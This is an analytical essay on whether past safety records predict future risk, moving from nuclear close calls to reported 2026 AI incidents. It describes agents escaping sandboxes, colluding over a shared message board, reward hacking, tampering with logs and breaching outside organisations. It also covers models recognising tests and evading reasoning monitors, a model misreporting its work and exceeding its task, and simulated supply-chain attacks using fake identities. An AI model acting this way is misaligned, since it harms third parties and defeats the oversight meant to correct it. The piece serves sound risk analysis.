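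A record is more likely to miss close calls than wars. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain wanted the torpedo made ready, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. The story became widely known only in 2002. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. His part became public in the 1990s. The US had a false alarm in November 1979, when a training scenario got into its live warning system and showed a large Soviet attack.

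There are probably other close calls that nobody outside a government or a military has heard of, since some of these stayed secret for so long. As with the red lights, counting them would leave the upper bound on the yearly risk at 3.9%, because twice as many close calls without a war would halve the upper bound on the danger of each. This is why people can cite the same events as proof of luck or as proof that the safeguards work.

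To learn more from close calls, a forecaster needs separate evidence of how near each came to war. If each of ten close calls had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 60%. With 20 close calls, it was 36%. At nuclear power plants, analysts can estimate such chances from how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how officers behave when a screen shows incoming missiles, and people disagree about Petrov's case partly because they disagree about what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

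The 3.9% is also an average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that when the rate varies, survival limits only its average over the whole period. The years since 1949 include both the Cuban missile crisis and the much calmer 1990s, so the average could be low even if the risk in a year like 1962 is high.

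## Whether AI's deployment record predicts safe deployment

AI companies have a much shorter record than the nuclear powers. Chatbots came into wide use only in late 2022, and companies have replaced the models behind them many times since. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots without a catastrophe, and some observers take this as evidence that later systems will be safe too.

In 2026, two leading companies were testing their AI agents when the agents broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People who trust AI's record and people who distrust it have both cited these break-ins as evidence.

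### The argument from safe use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which explains how the company decides whether a powerful model is safe enough to release, includes a version of this argument. An appendix lists evidence that could show a model will not cause severe harm on its own. One possible claim is "value alignment", which means that the model consistently avoids harmful actions in new situations. The appendix's possible evidence for this claim includes reports, monitoring or inspection of past deployments that "show no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures".

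OpenAI describes this as an illustration and lists it beside red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also requires a new assessment if a significant change in how people can use a model means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. The company therefore accepts in principle that a good record can go out of date.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that neither tests nor the behaviour of past models can provide strong evidence that a model is not secretly working against its developers. Such a model could act against them so rarely that testers never see it. If it did something catastrophic once in a million tasks on average, it would have a 99% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without incident, but it would act catastrophically about ten times in 10 million tasks for the public.

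The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will spread through dangerous work over decades, much as electricity spread through factories. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason newer methods had not replaced them. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop because each round of driving had to be safe enough to justify a larger one.

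Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that testing catches everything. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to have them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the chatbot, at least, was not doing highly consequential work.

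If they are right, AI's record is good partly because hospitals, regulators and companies have kept unproven systems out of dangerous jobs. This caution is a reason to expect safety for as long as it continues. It also means AI has been used little in those jobs, so its record there could not justify much faster adoption.

The commentator Richard Hanania relies more directly on history. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) argues that the risks of new technologies, other than medical and health discoveries, usually become apparent quickly. Cars, aeroplanes and railways killed people as soon as they came into use. If AI follows the same pattern, several years of heavy use without mass casualties are good evidence that it is not extremely dangerous.

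The pattern has exceptions outside medicine. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and chemists did not warn that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Early accidents can also reveal a hazard but not how large it could become. Nuclear power's two costliest accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, came decades after the first plants opened.

Others warn that AI's accidents could get worse. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports a speech by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Dublin on 14 October 2026. He called the year's incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet". He agreed that none had been major, but said major ones could happen within a couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure AI.

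Hanania and Hassabis both expect trouble to appear early, so the trouble that appeared in 2026 does not favour either view. They disagree about how much worse it could get.

### Counting AI incidents

AI does not have an incident-free record. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites counts from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count grew by about 55% each year.

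These figures do not show whether AI became more dangerous to use, because they don't account for how much people used it. The next table divides each count by the amount of use, under three assumptions about how fast use grew.

| Assumed growth in use per year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 149 | 194 | 251 |
| 55% | 149 | 150 | 151 |
| 100% | 149 | 117 | 91 |

The same counts are consistent with a rate that rose by two thirds or fell by more than a third.

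How much people use AI is hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. With a range that wide, the incident rate per hour of AI use at work would be uncertain by a factor of seven even with a perfect count of incidents.

Williams and Scurrell consider the AI Index's incident counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of very serious cases. They cite findings that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI they use, and that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. Changes in reporting also affect the count, which would double without any change in safety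 if the share of incidents that reach the public rose from 10% to 20%.

A total also combines very different events. Williams and Scurrell describe, among other harms, a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug and a deepfake video call that led a finance employee to transfer $25 million. The first was a product fault, and the second was a crime that AI made easier. Neither is much evidence about whether an agent might break into a computer system that nobody told it to attack.

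### The breaches of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills by running the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. To see what the models could do, it had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on public products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the break-in, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

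The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents used it to leave each other messages, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Some then searched for answers to the test on Hugging Face, using login details that other people had accidentally made public. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network, but the company found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

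Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026), says in a summary of their report that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

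OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Its technical report gives the sequence.

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same hacking test. They linked the activity to messages between agents, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
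- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert started the investigation that uncovered the breach.

The final alert came eight days after the break-in began and 54 days after agents first reached the internet. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned they had already been cancelled.

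OpenAI had been closely monitoring some of its work, including its internal coding agents, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models breached three organisations and that the earliest of the misconfigured tests took place in April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so an outsider counting incidents in June would have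 found none of them.

OpenAI had another escape in September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. The Greek technology site InfoCom describes an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

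| Incident | Where it arose | Known effect | Time until the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Testing, with safeguards off | Private data and code taken, servers compromised | 8 days |
| Three organisations, from April | Testing | Real systems breached | About three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's training escape, September | Training | Limited internet access | A few days at most |

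An agent's access to a Medicare portal in June also became public only in September.

None of the three incidents in the table arose from a customer's use of a released product, so they do not affect Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption in dangerous work. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, and the Hugging Face breach is a clear exception. A defender of their view could reply that connecting a model to tools and a network is already a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory.

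The July breach also exposes a gap in how OpenAI suggests assessing value alignment, which is to look for failures in past deployments. OpenAI never deployed the research model, so a reviewer who read that suggestion literally could ignore what the model did. Another line in the same appendix is better because it covers realistic tests as well as everyday use, and it lists an attempt to escape a container as evidence against the claim that a model follows its instructions.

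### What a forecaster could have known in January

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 52 documented incidents involving AI agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026. In one, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. In another, a lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that a chatbot had invented. The paper also describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that exposed data without the user clicking on anything.

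A forecaster could reasonably have used this record to predict more lost data, invented facts and security flaws in 2026, but would have had much less basis for predicting how often agents would break into outside companies without being told to.

If the forecaster had found no such break-ins over the same 118 months, the rule of three would have given an upper bound on their rate of about 0.3 a year. But for most of that time, no agent was capable of breaking in. If capable agents had existed for only the last six months, the bound would rise to six a year. Agents had breached at least four organisations by the end of July 2026, which would have been extremely surprising under the first bound but unremarkable under the second.

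Test results were a better guide to the risk than the absence of break-ins. Ng and colleagues cite tests by METR of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Across a set of research tasks, o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 30.4% of runs, even when testers had told it not to. On one task it did so in all 21 runs. AI developers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI identifies it as a primary cause of the Hugging Face breach. As with the vapour releases at Texas City, people had documented the precursor, but the reassuring statistic did not include it.

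A forecaster could also have checked whether companies were looking for unfamiliar dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify risks that nobody had yet listed. The study scored only written commitments, so some companies may have been doing more than they had promised.

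### What the old record did not cover

The agents in the July test worked with less supervision than most people give a chatbot, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. People mostly ask AI for things it can do, so years of ordinary use would include few examples of an agent working for days on a task it could not do.

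Internet access also changed. The sandboxes were supposed to prevent it, but their earlier success depended partly on the models inside them. A sandbox with a hidden flaw has a clean record until a model is able to find the flaw and tries to use it. The record does not show whether earlier models lacked the ability or did not try.

The number of agents mattered because they could share what they found. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. If they work separately, about one of them reaches it on average. If they share their discoveries, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way and all 1,200 can use it. A record of agents working alone provides almost no evidence about the risk of all of them gaining access together.

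Training may also have made the failures more frequent. Developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, so an agent that cheats unnoticed can still earn a reward, which makes future cheating more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to look for hidden files or probe the system's limits had increased as training went on, as had unauthorised messages between agents. Some of the model's training had taken place while the first message board was open.

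When a failure goes unnoticed in training, the model can learn to fail more often. This resembles the way success can make an organisation careless, but it can happen within weeks and without any change in staff attitudes.

### Engineering errors or a new kind of use

Many commentators see the 2026 incidents as ordinary mistakes with known remedies. A Bloomberg editorial, which ran in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, blames weak oversight and engineering flaws more than mysterious new abilities, and recommends standard sandbox controls and continuous monitoring. A Breakthrough Journal article argues there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compares the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. Its authors say they have no special expertise in AI.

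The limited harm supports this reading. The agents were looking for test answers, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check for what they were trying to fake.

Hanania compares the incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, which would not show that ordinary cars are as deadly. The comparison fits OpenAI's public products, which had safeguards that the test models lacked. It fits the July breach less well, because that test was not contained and caused damage to a third party.

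OpenAI has some evidence that its safeguards work. CyberScoop quotes the company's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold in the set-up ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records from the breach and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

A hundredfold reduction in risk per agent may not be enough if the public uses many more agents. If everything else were equal, 120,000 protected agents would carry the same total risk as 1,200 unprotected ones. Customers mostly give their agents easier tasks, which should lower the risk further. But the good record of public products reflects the models and their safeguards together, just as the Therac-20's record reflected its software and interlocks together. This matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach after OpenAI had removed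 some of its safeguards.

Better sandboxes would address only part of what the agents did. Some of the reasoning OpenAI published shows agents recognising that an attack on Hugging Face might be unauthorised. One agent paused over whether to run code there, and within six minutes another posted a message telling it to go ahead. The agents got out because of flaws in the sandbox, but those flaws don't explain why they continued after recognising the problem. OpenAI has therefore changed how it trains models as well as how it contains them.

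The investigators and OpenAI take the breach more seriously than the editorial writers do. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major one and might be the last we get. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed some earlier signs and failed to act on others.

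Before the Hugging Face breach, Stelling and colleagues gave several reasons why AI companies might not be able to learn safety gradually from accidents the way older industries did. AI could improve before adequate safeguards exist, some harms could be global or irreversible, and a capable system might hide its abilities from testers. The breach was neither global nor irreversible, and it led to changes, so it is an example of the gradual learning that they fear may stop being possible.

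On both readings, the flaws were fixable, and the old record did not cover thousands of hours of unsupervised work by agents without their usual safeguards. The readings differ on how long repairs will last. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for about a day, although the staff who made them did not understand the message board. It made much larger changes after the breach, but a model in training still escaped in September through a different flaw. Two failed repairs are too few to estimate how often repairs fail, but they are evidence against the idea that the system is safe after each escape once engineers have fixed the flaw.

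By November, OpenAI had changed its approach again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, and no longer relies on sandboxing alone but also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. IT之家 adds that OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

It is too early for a clean record to show that these measures work. IT之家's account of the November policy mentions the July and September escapes but no later ones. Even if none occurred in the 59 days between the September escape and the policy's publication, OpenAI had suspended its most important training for 11 of those days. By the rule of three, the remaining 48 days without an escape would be consistent with a rate of almost two a month.

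The small amount of damage is also weak evidence about future damage, because agents had enough control over some systems to do much more harm than they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, after incidents like this one, whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. Without that information, a forecaster cannot tell how close the breach came to disaster.

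The next escape may be harder to detect. According to InfoCom, OpenAI proposed in late 2026 that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate before a model passes each agreed level of capability. At the first level, they would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If so, a year without a detected failure would be weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model than for the one it replaced.

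## Whether steady gains in AI capability make sudden failures unlikely

AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a forecaster often has to judge a model with no record by the records of earlier models. That is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. The new model's failures should then be slightly worse versions of failures engineers have already seen, and each new danger should first appear in a form small enough to fix.

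People who argue this way add that newer models often behave better. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times cites independent evaluations in which newer, more capable models often did better on safety tests than their predecessors.

### The evidence for steady progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Measured from April 2024, the rate is about 15 points a year.

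| Model that set a record | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Eleven models set a new record between o1's release and June 2026, and none beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points. The 90% intervals for the latest record-holders are about six points wide, so each advance was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

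Progress looks less steady over a longer period. For models that do not reason at length before they answer, the rate is 6 points a year. A forecast that extended this older trend would have predicted less than half the progress that followed OpenAI's release of its first reasoning models in September 2024.

Some evidence also points to steady gains in safety. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Over several generations of models, AISI's testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. None of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, though the testers could still get past every model's safeguards.

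OpenAI's own measurements support the same conclusion. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's leading model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Sol was also about three times as likely as Astra to misrepresent its own capabilities.

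### How smooth gains produce abrupt results

An index of AI capability can rise smoothly even when the abilities it summarises appear suddenly. For example, an index might average the scores on 100 tests, each of which every model fails until a certain week and passes from then on. If models start passing one more test each week, the index rises by exactly one point a week.

A single task can also go from nearly impossible to routine through small improvements, if it has many steps and all of them must succeed. Write p for the chance of success at each step. If the steps are equally hard and independent of each other, then

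chance of completing n steps in a row = p^n

The average number of steps completed before the first failure is p + p² + … + p^n, which equals p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p). For a task with 32 steps, the two formulas give these results.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 97% | 20 | 38% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

A modest-sounding increase in the success rate per step, from 90% to 99%, makes a system 21 times as likely to complete a 32-step task, if steps fail independently. This effect is less surprising given that the failure rate per step falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%.

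The Last Ones, a hacking test from AISI, has 32 steps. According to The Decoder, a model starts without login details in a simulated network of about 20 computers and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. One model completed 16 steps on average. A later one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten.

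If the steps were independent and equally hard, an average of 16 completed steps would mean a success rate of 95.3% per step, and finishing 30% of attempts would require 96.3%. An improvement of one percentage point per step could explain the change. The 30% figure is imprecise, however, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

The same calculation shows that the assumption that every step is equally hard does not fit well. At 95.3% per step, the earlier model should have finished about 22% of its attempts, but it never finished one, since AISI counts GPT-5.5 as only the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks. If the earlier model also had ten attempts, the chance of no successes would have been about 9%. More likely, a few steps were much harder than the rest and kept stopping it.

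An ability can appear even more abruptly when some steps are much harder than others. If a model is certain to pass 31 of 32 steps but has a 10% chance at the other, it will finish 10% of its attempts, and one new skill could raise that to nearly 100%. Allowing a second, independent try at each step also matters. It would raise a 90% success rate per step to 99%, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps from 3% to 72%.

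The steps may also succeed or fail together. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with a good plan and have a 99% chance of success at each step, while the other half begin with a bad plan and have an 81% chance. The average success rate on the first step is still 90%, but the model finishes 36% of its attempts instead of the 3% it would finish if the steps were independent.

AISI's hardest test produced a much sharper jump. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while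 GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 completed runs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved all 12. Eleven successes in 11 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%, but not with one near zero. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about two months after Sol.

The conditions were easier than those in most real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without breaking in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. These are good reasons not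 to extend the result to real companies, but they do not explain why one model always failed and the next always succeeded.

The same two models differed less on other tests. Irregular, a security testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks involving real software and hardware, compared with 14% for Sol, and 30% of the medium tasks, compared with 15%. Part of the jump on Zero Energy must therefore come from AISI's scoring, which would have given a model that got most of the way in the same result as one that made no progress.

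A forecaster who tracks partial progress can get more warning. When a model completes an average of 16 of 32 steps, the forecaster can reasonably expect a later model to finish soon. But the pace of progress can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 5.9 times at the revised rate, compared with 2.8 times at the earlier one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models had gone beyond earlier projections. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recalls a larger misjudgement of this kind in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He and most other AI researchers had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away.

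### Fewer failures, worse failures

Newer models could fail less often and still do more harm, because

expected harm = number of failures × average harm per failure

Suppose a company's old model makes 100 serious mistakes a year at an average cost of $1,000 each, for a total of $100,000. Its new model makes half as many, but each one costs ten times as much, so the total is $500,000. A safety test that counts mistakes would show a 50% improvement even though the expected harm rose fivefold. If a few enormous failures cause most of the harm, as in the nuclear industry, a count would be even more misleading.

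Companies have an incentive to give more capable models access to more important systems, where a mistake can do more damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples from ordinary software. In 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both errors were mundane, and the harm was large because of what the software controlled.

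Newer models do not always misbehave less often than older ones. AISI gave five models hacking tasks with clear rules, and The Decoder reports how often each one tried to cheat.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. With that many runs, chance alone can easily move the rate by three percentage points in either direction, so the three OpenAI models may all be equally prone to cheating. Over the same four months, their capability scores from Epoch AI rose from 156.5 to 161.1. If models stay equally prone to breaking rules but become able to do more damage, expected harm will rise even though the safety score looks stable.

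### The treacherous turn

Most of these failures could be mistakes or shortcuts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well as a strategy. If its goals conflicted with its developers' goals, it would have a reason to cooperate while it was weak, because people would correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved. That reason would disappear once it was strong enough to resist them. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

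In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which driverless vehicles and military drones sometimes cause accidents, and smarter versions cause fewer. People in this scenario conclude that making AI smarter makes it safer. They are right about each new version until one is capable enough to stop cooperating, which they could not have predicted from the earlier record.

In terms of probability,

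odds that an AI is hostile after a good record = odds before × (chance that a hostile AI behaves well ÷ chance that a safe AI behaves well)

If both would certainly behave well while weak, the fraction in brackets is 1, and a record of any length leaves the odds unchanged.

Critics doubt that a weak AI could hide its goals so well. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that an AI with bad values would reveal them through clumsy behaviour before it learned to deceive people, which he called a "sordid stumble". If a hostile AI reveals its goals once in 1,000 tasks on average, its chance of completing 10,000 tasks without doing so is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence that it is safe. If it reveals them only once in 100,000 tasks, the chance is 90%, and the same record would be almost no evidence of safety.

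The dispute is therefore partly about whether an AI would learn to hide bad goals before it first acted on them. Steady progress supports the critics' case, because gradual improvement should include a period when an AI is willing to deceive people but not yet good at it. But developers who catch a clumsy deception will probably train the model not to repeat it. That training might remove the hostile goal or only the clumsiness, and the model's good behaviour afterwards would look the same in either case.

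Bostrom's argument also depends on the AI keeping its goals from one task to the next. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones could not easily carry out a long plan, although the agents in OpenAI's July test passed information to each other through a shared message board.

Developers can test whether a model is able to deceive them, rather than rely on its good behaviour. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives. Causing such harm would require the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these. The argument does not depend on the model's goals, so a treacherous AI could not defeat it merely by behaving well, though it could still do badly on purpose in tests of its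 abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six outside reviewers examine DeepMind's argument and object that severe harm does not always require stealth, citing Knight Capital and CrowdStrike as counterexamples. They also ask how long the conclusion would remain valid. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. This assumption relies on smooth progress between tests. The reviewers point out that developers are working to improve some of the relevant abilities because these also make the product more useful. They recommend stating in advance what behaviour would show that the argument no longer holds.

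### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaved well only during tests would have to recognise when people were testing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the two models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. He thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without any visible sign. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an agent inside one of its own sandboxes identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures.

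The steady improvement in safety scores that optimists cite could come from models getting better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of its tests, they will measure 0.1%. The safety score has improved fivefold, but both models misbehave in 1% of customers' tasks.

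Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that realises its targets are simulated might attack them more freely, as people do in video games. To interpret its behaviour, testers therefore need to know whether it believed the targets were real.

They can get some idea by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade the systems that monitor this reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed them to. It saw no evidence of models hiding their reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading the monitors than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the report that thezvi quotes.

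In that report, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what its developers intend, though it was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading and models to become harder to control over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

### When newer models do worse

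GPT-6.1 Astra was a clear exception to the rule that newer models behave better. OpenAI shelved it in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

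Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a possible cause. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised behaviour. A developer can therefore make a model less safe while fixing something customers complain about. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later.

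Both sides can cite this case as evidence. OpenAI found the problem before any customer used the model, as people who expect failures to be early and small would predict. But the model after Astra was less safe, so the improvement from Sol to Astra did not guarantee that the next model would be at least as safe.

Even that improvement depends on which test is used. AISI put OpenAI's models in a simulation where they could carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people install. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. The results for GPT-5.5's two successors contradict the ranking in OpenAI's own test.

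| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: model completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

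Greater ability explains some of the increase, because

rate of completed attacks = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds

If both models had attempted attacks in 40% of runs, Sol would have needed to succeed in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73% to produce AISI's figures. Astra could then have completed over four times as many attacks without being any more willing to attack. The distinction between capability and willingness matters to forecasters because the absence of completed attacks by GPT-5.5 may show only that it was not capable enough.

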